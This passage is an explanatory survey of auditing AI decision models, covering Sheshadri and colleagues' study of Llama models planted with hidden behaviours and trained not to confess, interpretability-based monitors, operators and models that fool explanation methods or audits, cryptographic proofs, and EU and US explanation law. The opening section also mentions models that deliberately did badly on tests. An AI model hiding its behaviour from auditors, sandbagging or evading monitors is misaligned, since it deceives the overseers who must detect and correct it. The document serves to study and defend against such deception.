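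Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, because a single model is a narrow test. They planted 14 behaviours across them, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. Some models learned the behaviour from documents describing it and others from example conversations. All had further training not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. The agent had to discover the behaviour without knowing which one to look for, unlike the examiner in *ToxScreen*.

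| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Access | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Query access | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue, without the chat format | Control of the raw prompt | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts for the model to write the user's next message | Control of the raw prompt | 53.2% |
| Many varied opening words for the model's reply | Control of the raw prompt | 51.6% |
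| Internal activity altered to make the model more honest | Weight access | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internal activity, though an ordinary chat service would not offer them. They worked because a second model generated many varied inputs. When the agent had to write its own inputs, it succeeded about 35% of the time, no better than with chat alone. Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest made the results worse, because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent pursued them.

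Tools that read or alter internal activity helped with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker form of training against confessing. One such model opposed AI regulation. The agent succeeded with it once in 16 attempts using chat alone, eight times using sparse features and 14 times using a tool that answers questions about internal activity. But it succeeded 15 times using varied prompts.

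The hardest models were trained on example conversations and then trained more strongly against confessing. The average success rate on these was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of the 56 models most resemble a real model with a hidden fault. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop naturally, because narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of the model's activity.

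The scoring was also generous, since one correct guess out of ten counted as success. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model that had none. Query access may also be too limited to find some faults. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which query access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

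### Monitors in production

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work. Lindsey writes that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, partly because a full account has proved difficult. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

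According to Lindsey, tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are proving practical and are forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary defence. That fits the evidence from audits, where they suggested causes that other methods had missed but also produced false details and missed some behaviours entirely. When a monitor raises an alarm, Anthropic can rerun the case with changes or search the training data. A company that rents the model can also rerun the case, but it has to ask Anthropic to search the training data.

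## What can be checked when the operator may be dishonest?

A company that asks its supplier to search the training data has to trust the supplier's answer. A borrower who is refused a loan likewise has to trust the lender's explanation, even though the borrower and lender may end up in a dispute.

### Explanations from an interested party

An operator can mislead without lying by picking a convenient explanation method. Bordt and colleagues show that it can also choose the method's settings, the comparison group and the model itself, and can defend many different choices. On German credit data, a common type of black-box model had more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could give different reasons when both made the same prediction. A lender could therefore choose between equally accurate models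 by looking at the reasons they produce.

A harmless-looking explanation is evidence of a harmless model only if a discriminatory model would have been less likely to produce one. An operator with so many options could probably have found one whether or not the model discriminated. Bordt and colleagues add that people who deal with each other repeatedly have a reason to be truthful, but a borrower often gets a single explanation and never returns. Researchers have also built models that discriminate while their explanations look fair, so deliberate deception is possible.

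Bordt and colleagues advise an examiner who can query the model to ignore the operator's explanations and test the decisions directly, for example with outcome tests. The examiner may use techniques that resemble explanation methods, as long as he or she designs and runs them. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this.

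### Comparing artificial and real cases

An examiner who runs LIME or SHAP still relies on the model to behave normally during the examination. Many of the altered copies that these methods submit look unlike any real applicant. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, check whether a model treats the copies differently:

1. Collect real cases and the model's decisions on them.
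2. Take a second set of real cases, and score how well each decision agrees with the decisions on the most similar cases in the first set.
3. Score the explanation method's artificial cases in the same way.
4. Suspect deception if the artificial cases score much worse than the real ones.

The check was tested on COMPAS, German credit and US crime data. With SHAP, the difference in scores was at most 0.00 for the three honest models and at least 0.12 for the five deceptive ones. With LIME, the figures were 0.11 and 0.12. A threshold could therefore separate the two groups perfectly, but with LIME it had to fall between 0.11 and 0.12, and an examiner would have to choose it without knowing which models were deceptive. The range is probably this narrow because LIME's copies are less realistic, so even an honest model behaves erratically on them.

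Carmichael and Scheirer also discarded the suspicious copies and ran the explanations again, which showed that race was important in the deceptive COMPAS models. All the test models followed simple rules, and real models may be harder to judge. The check also can't detect a lender that merely picks a convenient comparison group.

### Checking explanations without querying the model

Applicants who cannot query a model could pool the decisions and explanations they received. Suppose a lender tells one of them that it refuses everyone with savings below 2,000 euros who asks to borrow more than 15,000 euros. If someone else in the pool fits this description but got a loan, the explanation is wrong.

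Such a person is hard to find. If the description fits one applicant in 1,000, a pool of 1,000 people will contain about one. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves that the number of cases needed for an audit can grow roughly in inverse proportion to the smallest share of the population that any explanation covers.

This share can be tiny when a model has many inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, in an artificial example with d inputs, a linear explanation of certain cases must either be wrong for at least a sixth of the population it covers or cover no more than 3^(1−d) of the population. With 20 inputs, that is about one person in 1.2 billion. Checking may be easier on real data, and they accept that people can check anchors on tables with few inputs. Their results do not cover SHAP.

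They conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that a model is trustworthy, and that the only solution is an auditor with more access to the model. An auditor who can submit invented applications can create as many as needed that fit the lender's description. But that auditor can also test the decisions directly, as Bordt and colleagues recommend.

### What a limited number of queries can certify

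Direct tests have a limit too, because an operator may change its model after the audit. If the auditor repeats the old queries, the new model has to give the same answers, but it can treat everyone else differently. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much unfairness this allows. If the auditor can check B people, the operator can always increase the gap in approval rates by at least

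(N − B) / s_max

Here s_max is the size of the larger group, and N is the number of people whose decisions the operator could reverse to widen the gap. These people are the refused members of the favoured group and the approved members of the other group.

Suppose each group has 1,000 people and the audited model approves 500 in each, so there is no gap. N is then 500 + 500 = 1,000. If the auditor checks 200 people, the operator can later create a gap of (1,000 − 200) / 1,000, or 80 percentage points. The gap is limited to 80 points only if everyone the auditor checks is someone whose decision the operator would want to reverse. If the auditor must instead check 100 people from each group and estimate the original gap to within 5 points, the later gap can reach 89.5 points.

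The calculation describes the worst case, in which the operator can build a model with any pattern of decisions and doesn't mind losing money on bad loans. When Verma and colleagues limited the operator to ordinary types of model, the gaps were smaller. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) that if a model can fit any data, no strategy for choosing queries guards against later changes to the model better than random sampling. They argue that regulators need more than query access.

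### Hiding which cases the auditor is checking

An operator that recognises an audit can also falsify its answers while the audit is under way. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) report in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* that, with 200 people from each group, changing two answers is enough to hide a gap of one percentage point between the groups. They cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scams in its public library of advertisements, ran the same searches itself and deleted the advertisements it found.

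Godinot and colleagues propose an oblivious audit, in which the operator doesn't know which answers the auditor reads:

1. The operator and the auditor agree on a large set of cases, such as 2,000 loan applications.
2. The operator runs its model on all of them and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a short digest of the table, which reveals none of the answers but prevents the operator from changing them later.
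3. The auditor secretly picks 400 cases at random. To read one answer, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 in that answer's position and a 0 everywhere else.
4. The operator multiplies each answer by the matching entry in the list and adds up the results, without decrypting anything. Every product is zero except the one for the chosen answer, so the encrypted total is that answer.
5. The auditor decrypts the total and checks it against the digest. After reading all 400 answers, the auditor calculates the gap between groups.

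Each request takes about 0.001 seconds for a 128-kilobyte table and 0.12 seconds for a one-gigabyte table. The operator doesn't have to modify its model.

The auditor also includes some cases whose real answers are already known, for example from using the operator's public service. A false answer to any of these exposes the deception. Godinot and colleagues calculated how often 50 such cases would catch an operator that needed to hide half of its gap:

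| Data and groups compared | Caught in an ordinary audit | Caught in an oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card customers, by gender | 20% | 36% |
| COMPAS, by race | 68% | 90% |
| Hate speech, by language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The hate speech figures are low because the gap was small and one group made up only 8% of the cases, so the operator had to falsify very few answers.

The improvement depends on how confident the operator wants to be of passing. For the credit card data, the calculation assumes the operator falsifies 152 of 13,500 answers, enough to remove the whole gap. An operator willing to accept roughly even odds of passing could falsify only about 75. That is the same proportion as in the ordinary audit, so the auditor would be no more likely to catch the operator than in that audit.

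Sometimes several auditors must work together, because each hospital or employer holds only some of the relevant cases and cannot share sensitive records. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which auditors share only counts of decisions. An auditor who secretly works for the operator can send false counts. Without a defence, two such auditors among 22 were enough to make a language model with a fairness gap of 23 percentage points appear fair. The system therefore gives less weight to auditors whose reports are inconsistent from one round to the next. With this defence, no moderately or very unfair model passed the audit in tests, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. The tests assume that dishonest auditors do not coordinate and that the operator answers queries normally.

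### Proving which model is running

An operator can check its own model file with a hash. Outsiders cannot do this without the file, but they can check cryptographic proofs that the operator supplies. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes one model without revealing it. With each decision, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed model produced the decision but reveals nothing else about the model. The operator can no longer switch models unnoticed, so the limit calculated by Verma and colleagues would not apply.

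*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the order of the steps in an audit matters, because an operator that knows the audit cases beforehand can prepare a model that behaves well mainly on those cases. One such model was more than 99% accurate in the audit and less than 30% accurate on new cases. Six of the nine published schemes reviewed in the paper were at least partly vulnerable.

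Their solution is for the operator to commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh cases. With n cases, the probability that the measured error rate differs from the true one by more than δ is at most

2e^(−2nδ²)

For 10,000 cases and a δ of 0.02, this is about 0.0007. An auditor who wants an error rate of at most 5% can pass models whose measured rate is at most 7%, and a model with a true rate above 9% will almost certainly fail. Halving δ requires four times as many cases.

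*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) lets an operator prove that a decision and its LIME explanation both came from the committed model. The customer and the operator each contribute a random number to the choice of altered copies of the input that LIME uses, so the operator can't pick convenient ones. For small neural networks, a proof took at most 1.5 minutes to create and 0.12 seconds to check. The proof shows that the operator ran LIME correctly, but LIME may still describe the model poorly, and the operator may have chosen LIME's settings to suit itself.

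The time needed to produce a proof varies greatly with the model and the claim. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) reports that proofs for models of tabular data take less than a second per decision, though this is several orders of magnitude slower than running the model alone. *Certified but Private* (2026) reports that FairProof, a method for proving that a model treats similar people alike, becomes exponentially slower as a network gains neurons. For language models, *NanoZK* (2026) divides the proof by layer, so an auditor does not have to check every layer. The operator must commit to the proofs for all the layers before it learns which ones the auditor will check.

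Proving how a model was trained is harder still. *ReplayAudit* (2026) lists a system that needs 122 to 249 seconds to prove each step of fine-tuning a language model, so 1,000 steps would take 34 to 69 hours. Such proofs could help detect poisoning. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the operator commits to its training data and weights and proves that the data produced the weights. Auditors can then request calculations on the hidden data, such as the number of loans of exactly 7,313 euros.

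### Inspecting weights, records and staff

A proof covers only the claim that someone thought to specify. A regulator with legal powers to inspect an operator can investigate more widely. Records could show that a model was trained to predict medical spending instead of health, and staff could explain why they rejected a fairer model. An examiner with the source code and training data could retrain the model with other settings. Bordt and colleagues point out that an examiner with this access could detect a manipulated explanation, though the operator's choice of a convenient explanation method would remain hard to challenge.

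Legal powers depend on the operator's cooperation. Godinot and colleagues cite the social network X, which the European Commission fined €120 million in 2025, as a company that did not provide required access to data. They also mention that Facebook once gave researchers faulty data that undermined published work. Inspectors therefore need to confirm that they have received the right files. For a model's weights, they could do this by checking them against a commitment published beforehand.

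| Method | What it can establish | What a dishonest operator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | How the model answered those cases | Recognise the audit, or change the model afterwards |
| Oblivious audit | The gap between groups on an agreed set of cases | Falsify answers across the whole set |
| Commitment and proofs | That the committed model produced a decision | Give the model inaccurate details about an applicant |
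| Inspection of weights, code and training data | How developers built the model and what it computes | Hand over incomplete or incorrect files |
| Records and interviews | Why people made particular choices | Destroy records or give false answers |

### Trade secrets, privacy and security

Operators object that deeper access would expose trade secrets. This is a good argument against making every model public, but a weaker one against letting a regulator inspect a model in confidence. Courts must decide whether secrecy can justify withholding an explanation from an applicant. Zero-knowledge proofs keep the weights hidden, and an oblivious audit reveals no more answers than an ordinary audit with the same number of cases. For credit models that use tabular data, the proofs are fast enough that secrecy is a poor reason to refuse all outside checks. For large language models, confidential inspection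 is currently more practical than proving the whole training process.

Privacy is a stronger objection to sharing training data and past decisions, which may contain medical or financial records. Auditors can sometimes avoid taking copies by exchanging counts, as in the system designed by Biswas and colleagues, or by examining the records on the operator's premises. But someone looking for planted examples usually has to search the individual records, by hand or with a program.

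Access to weights also creates a security risk, because a thief could copy the model or use its gradients to craft inputs that fool it. Casper and colleagues, who favour deeper access, propose technical, physical and legal safeguards. For example, an auditor could work on a computer that the operator controls and take away only the results. The operator could then watch what the auditor tests, so the auditor should draw the test cases only after the operator has committed to its model.

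## What do transparency laws require, and can the methods meet them?

Operators seldom open their models to outsiders unless a law requires it. Some laws in the United States and the European Union require an operator to explain a decision to the person it affects. Others require information for regulators or for the company that buys the system. Bordt and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that the EU has no general rule that every AI decision must be explainable. The explanation a person can demand depends on the type of decision and how much of it was automated.

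Four laws matter most to a refused borrower:

| Law | When the duty arises | What the borrower can get | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | A lender refuses credit or worsens its terms | The specific principal reasons | Already in force |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | A computer alone makes a decision with serious effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved, and a way to contest the decision | May 2018 |
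| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data | A clear and comprehensible explanation, and a review | 20 November 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A decision with serious effects rests on the output of a listed high-risk system | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, though this is open to dispute |

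### Specific reasons under US law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. After a refusal, the lender must either state its reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires specific reasons, including the principal ones. A lender cannot simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

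The regulation's official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. The lender may not omit a principal reason, such as the age of the car being financed, even if the applicant would find it puzzling. However, the lender can give a reason such as "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant.

This duty suits feature attribution, because a lender can rank the inputs and report the top few. The commentary doesn't prescribe one method for choosing the reasons, and the lender doesn't have to give the applicant a counterfactual or advice. It is harder to guarantee that the reported reasons are accurate. In the FinRegLab tests, two SHAP tools often produced partly different lists of inputs for the same refusal. If the inputs had one correct ranking, at least one of the lists would often be wrong, and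 a lender could break the law without knowing it. If both lists are acceptable, "principal reason" has no single meaning for such a model, and lenders have more freedom than the wording suggests.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency responsible for Regulation B, said in a 2022 circular that a lender could not excuse a vague notice by saying its model was complex. It also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for some models. In a second circular, in 2023, the Bureau said that the standard reasons lenders copy from sample forms might not be specific enough. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped could not just write "purchasing history".

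The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025. Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, because the circulars only interpreted an existing duty. The withdrawal did remove the regulator's published view that a lender must validate its explanation tool. That view was well founded, since a lender that has never tested its tool has no good grounds for believing that the reasons it gives are the real ones.

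The Fair Credit Reporting Act also helps applicants correct errors in their files. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must name the agency that supplied it, and the applicant can then get a free copy and dispute mistakes. If the report contains another person's missed payment, this helps the applicant more than any attribution would.

### The end of disparate impact in Regulation B

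The disparate impact doctrine concerns groups rather than the single applicant who receives a notice of reasons. Under it, a lending policy can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if the lender did not intend the harm. The lender can defend the policy by showing a business need for it, and the other side can reply that a less discriminatory policy would meet the same need. In April 2026 the bureau issued a rule removing disparate impact from Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026.

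The bureau bases its argument on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits. The Act lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on when allowing disparate-impact claims under other laws. Supporters of the change add that disparate-impact doctrine pushes lenders to take race into account to balance their numbers. Opponents reply that Regulation B had long stated, citing the Act's legislative history, that Congress intended an effects test. They also argue that a ban on deliberate discrimination misses models that discriminate without anyone intending it.

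The rule changes what someone examining a model has to prove. If a lender's model refuses everyone in one postcode, the resulting gap in approvals between groups could start a case under disparate impact. Deliberate discrimination, which lawyers call disparate treatment, remains illegal, but to prove it an examiner has to show that the lender used group membership itself or chose the postcode in order to exclude people. Changing only an applicant's group in the input can reveal that the model uses it directly, and attribution can reveal reliance on postcode, but neither can reveal why the lender included postcode. That evidence would have to come from emails, records of rejected models and interviews with staff. The rule therefore gives less weight to outcome tests, which are among the most reliable tools available, and more to intentions, which explanation methods cannot establish.

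The change does not settle the matter for every loan. Courts have the final say on what the Act means. A separate statute, the Fair Housing Act, covers home loans, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under it in 2015. States can also set their own rules, such as Colorado's SB 26-189 on automated decisions, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

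Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits when a computer alone can make decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are allowed only in limited circumstances, such as when a contract makes them necessary or the person has explicitly agreed. In those two cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences. They have to request it, and the company normally has a month to reply.

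Scholars disagreed for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. One reason, according to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026), is that the GDPR explicitly mentions an explanation only in recital 71, part of its non-binding preamble. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, both in credit-scoring cases, have since resolved much of the disagreement.

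The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had supplied a score to a bank, which then refused a loan. The applicant might have had no one to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA could argue that it had decided nothing and the bank could argue that its own staff had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The duty to explain then falls on the agency, which knows how the score works.

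No explanation of a scoring model can establish whether a bank draws strongly on the score, because that depends on the bank's habits. The bank's decision records can show those habits. Suppose the bank refused 97 of the last 100 applicants who scored below a certain level and approved nearly everyone above it. The bank evidently decided most cases by the score, even if an employee signed every letter.

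The SCHUFA ruling did not settle how detailed an explanation must be. The court's Advocate General, who advises it before it rules, had recommended giving both the overall weight of each factor and the reasons for the individual result. Górski reports that an Amsterdam appeal court required only the overall weights, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar position. Under that approach, an applicant would learn that income usually counts heavily, but not that a missed payment had decided their case.

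The second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, made such a general account hard to defend. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles" behind the actual result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand them.

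The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, so it favours that method over SHAP. The small lender from the earlier example could tell its applicant that with low debt, the risk would have been 0.20 and the loan approved. The SHAP value for debt doesn't show this. US rules favour SHAP instead, because a notice must list the principal reasons for a refusal but need not say what would have changed the result. A lender that works in both markets may therefore need two explanations of the same refusal.

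A counterfactual alone may not satisfy the ruling. It describes one altered application, while "procedure and principles" implies some account of which data the company used and how they led to the score. The GDPR also gives people the right to get a copy of their personal data and have mistakes corrected. With the data and a suitable counterfactual, an applicant could find an error and learn whether it affected the result.

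### Trade secrets and the limits of one explanation

Dun & Bradstreet had refused to disclose more, claiming that its methods were trade secrets. The court ruled that a company claiming secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the applicant may see. National law cannot rule out disclosure in advance just because a trade secret is involved. This procedure is a form of the confidential inspection that auditors have proposed, though it starts only when someone brings a complaint.

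US courts have been more willing to accept secrecy. Górski cites the case of Loomis, a Wisconsin defendant who objected to the use of the proprietary COMPAS tool. The courts accepted the lack of an explanation because the decision had a separate rationale.

The EU ruling has encouraged high expectations of explanations. The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) represents more than 40 national consumer groups. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it argues that an explanation must contain enough for people to exercise their other rights, including the right to complain. Its example is an explanation that reveals that a system used biased data or was never properly validated.

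BEUC is right that people can make little use of a right to complain if they cannot tell whether anything went wrong. But no method for explaining a single decision can show that a model was poorly validated, because validation is part of the developer's work, which these methods do not examine. Bias usually becomes visible only when someone compares decisions about many people. An applicant would need documents and statistics as well as an explanation, and a regulator is better placed to demand them. BEUC proposes that a person first request an explanation and then complain to a regulator, which makes more sense if a suspicious explanation is enough to start an investigation.

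### The new rules for consumer credit

Article 18(8) of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive covers more decisions than Article 22 of the GDPR. As Górski points out, it applies whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing, so a bank cannot avoid the duty to explain by having an employee approve the result. The borrower can request an explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. They can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the decision. EU countries have had to apply their national laws implementing the directive since 20 November 2026.

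The directive does not define "logic", "significance" or "effects". Górski lists what an explanation might contain, from only the fact that the lender used AI to a full set of formulas. Between these extremes are many options, such as describing the data the lender used, how each kind of data affects applicants in general, or how it affected this applicant. Because the GDPR uses similar words, the Dun & Bradstreet ruling is a strong guide to the directive's meaning, and it rules out both extremes.

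The reference to risks is less familiar, but it could be useful. One risk of automated processing is that an equally good model would have decided differently. If lenders had to report how often this happens for applicants like the one they refused, borrowers would get some of the evidence that can justify reversing a decision. The wording doesn't require this reading, and lenders will probably prefer a general warning that models make mistakes.

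### Article 86 of the AI Act

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, education and assessing a person's creditworthiness. *Article 86*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, sets out a right to an explanation when an operator (a "deployer" in the Act) bases a decision on the output of almost any system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the operator to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

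The article applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right. Górski concludes that it does not cover credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive does. That is right for ordinary consumer loans but not for all credit. The directive excludes mortgages, for example, and the GDPR right may not help if an employee played a real part in the refusal. A mortgage applicant in that position might still need Article 86, as might a job candidate rejected by a recruiter who relied on an AI ranking. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the article may have limited practical impact because the GDPR overshadows it. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling has probably strengthened that effect.

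It is also unclear when the right begins to have any effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus, postponed much of the AI Act in July 2026. The rules for Annex III systems in the first three sections of Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and National Law Review confirms that this delay covers credit assessment. The regulation did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. Under the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, Article 86 therefore keeps the general date of 2 August 2026, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* also gives.

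An operator could object that no system is legally high-risk yet, because the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk has been postponed. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to systems listed in Annex III, and that the list already exists. The applicant's reading follows the timetable more closely, but it fits oddly with Article 13, which requires the company that built a system to give the operator the information needed to interpret its output, but only from December 2027. An employer that bought a recruitment system could therefore have to give candidates an explanation more than a year before its supplier has to help produce one.

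The amended Article 111 applies the Act to high-risk systems already in use before the December 2027 date only if their design changes significantly after it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Lenders retrain their models regularly, so whether the Act covers their older systems will depend largely on whether retraining counts as a significant change in design, a term the article does not define.

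The AI Omnibus did not change the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it was part of a wider package that the Commission published in November 2025. That package also proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR.

### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness and stability, then decided which properties each part of the Act requires. For Article 86, they concluded that an explanation should name all the inputs that mattered and no others, stay stable and be short. They gave resistance to manipulation half the weight of stability.

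The overall score for Article 86 is the average of three parts, each on a scale up to 1. Their ratings produce these results for four methods described earlier, with a program called DiCE representing counterfactuals:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Counterfactuals (DiCE) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
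| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Sovrano and colleagues ranked SHAP first for all the parts of the Act they considered. They took initial ratings from ChatGPT, then revised every one after reviewing the literature. They state that the scores do not prove compliance. Changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not change the order of the methods.

They did not test the ratings themselves in this way, and SHAP's lead depends on them. Anchors and counterfactuals got the lowest rating for stability, 1, because their searches are partly random and can give different results each time. SHAP got 4, although *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* found that random comparison groups can change which input it ranks first. If SHAP's stability were also rated 1, its robustness would fall to 0.40 and its overall score to 0.67, just behind anchors. SHAP's top mark for faithfulness is also generous, since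 Sovrano and colleagues give it for exact SHAP values and acknowledge that the usual approximations can be less faithful.

The legal requirements also conflict, because a short explanation of a model with 652 inputs has to leave out many that had some influence. In the FinRegLab tests, improving the four named inputs seldom reversed a refusal. Article 86 eases the conflict by requiring the "main elements" of the decision, but somebody still has to decide how much of the decision those elements must account for. A lender could report that share, for example by stating how far the risk falls when all the named inputs improve.

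Article 86 also requires an explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure, which no explanation method covers. An attribution cannot show whether a loan officer read the score, had the authority to overrule it or ever overruled one. The operator has to describe its procedure, and its records of overruled scores would be the best evidence that the description is true.

*How should AI decisions be explained?* (2024), an earlier legal analysis, was less favourable about the methods as a group. It derived requirements from several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability. It concluded that each area needs explanations with different properties, and that existing methods do not fully meet the requirements. The main gaps were in correctness and in estimates of how confident one can be in an explanation. The theorems and disagreement studies support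 that conclusion better than they support a ranking with one clear winner.

### Explanation or justification

Even a faithful explanation may be useless to the person who receives it. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) showed explanations to legal experts and practitioners and asked how these fitted the GDPR. The participants found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Górski describes similar results from earlier work with lawyers, who were unsure what to make of text highlighted by SHAP or LIME. Lawyers are used to facts, evidence and arguments, which the highlighting did not provide.

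Górski concludes that borrowers need a justification more than a technical explanation. The argument borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. A judge has to give reasons based on the facts and the law, which others can examine, but is not expected to describe their brain activity or stray thoughts during the hearing. Similarly, a Polish court that consults an expert cannot justify its judgment merely by reporting that the expert decided the matter. Górski thinks a bank should not be able to justify a decision merely by citing a credit score either.

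Such a justification would set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual rules, and connect them with an argument. Górski finds support for this in data protection guidelines, which tell companies to state what categories of data they used, why these are relevant and how they used the resulting profile in the decision. The small lender might explain why high debt together with a missed payment makes default much more likely, and why it will not accept a risk above 0.35.

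A justification would be more useful than an attribution to a borrower who wants to contest a refusal. An attribution states which factors influenced the model's decision, which gives the borrower nothing to dispute. The borrower can dispute a justification because it makes claims that may be false. For example, if the lender writes that an unstable income makes repayment doubtful, the borrower can produce a permanent employment contract.

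A justification may have nothing to do with the real cause of a decision. The hiring models tested by Karvonen and Marks gave ordinary reasons even for decisions that depended on race or gender. A bank's staff, or a language model working for them, could write an equally plausible letter for any refusal. Górski's comparison with judges also assumes that a higher court can decide the case again. Borrowers usually lack that safeguard, because a lender's review may consist of the same lender looking at the same score.

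Justification therefore cannot replace faithful explanation, though it may be better to send to the borrower. The lender should have to derive the letter from tested explanations of the model and keep the test results for a regulator to inspect. The borrower would then get an argument they can answer, and the regulator could check that the argument describes the decision the lender made.

### Duties that help to find bias

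Bias and poisoning usually show up across many cases or in a model's construction, so the duties most likely to expose them are owed to operators and regulators. Most are in the AI Act:

| Duty or power | Who gets the information | Use against bias | Use against poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations for individuals | The person affected | Low, because they cover one case | Almost none |
| Examining data for bias (Article 10) | The developer | High, if it has data on group membership | Low |
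| Instructions for operators (Article 13) | The operator | Some, if they report results by group | Low |
| Protection against attacks (Article 15) | The developer, and regulators who inspect its work | None | High in principle |
| Monitoring in use (Articles 26 and 72) | The operator and the developer | Some, if they compare groups | Some, once a trigger is used |
| Access for authorities that protect fundamental rights (Article 77) | Equality bodies and similar authorities | High, if the records include groups | Low |

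Outcome tests need data on group membership, which privacy law makes hard to collect. The AI Omnibus added Article 4a, which allows developers and operators to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. They also have to restrict access to the sensitive data, protect it and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The article states that it does not oblige operators to look for bias, so a lender can still avoid finding out whether its model is biased.

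One of the conditions may also hinder independent checks, because it bars other parties from receiving or otherwise accessing the sensitive data. This appears to rule out giving a copy to an outside auditor. The auditor might instead design the test and have the lender run it and report only the totals for each group. But the lender could then falsify the totals, so this arrangement would need some of the protections against dishonest operators.

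Article 77 lets equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights request the documents from the national authority that supervises AI systems, which can in turn demand them from the developer or operator. Górski notes that the supervising authorities can also obtain source code in some circumstances. The EU's AI Office supervises some systems itself and can order their operators to provide access to them and explain them. It can fine operators for misleading answers and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on those that refuse to cooperate. A refused borrower has no comparable powers, so regulators are in a much better position to test whether an explanation is true.

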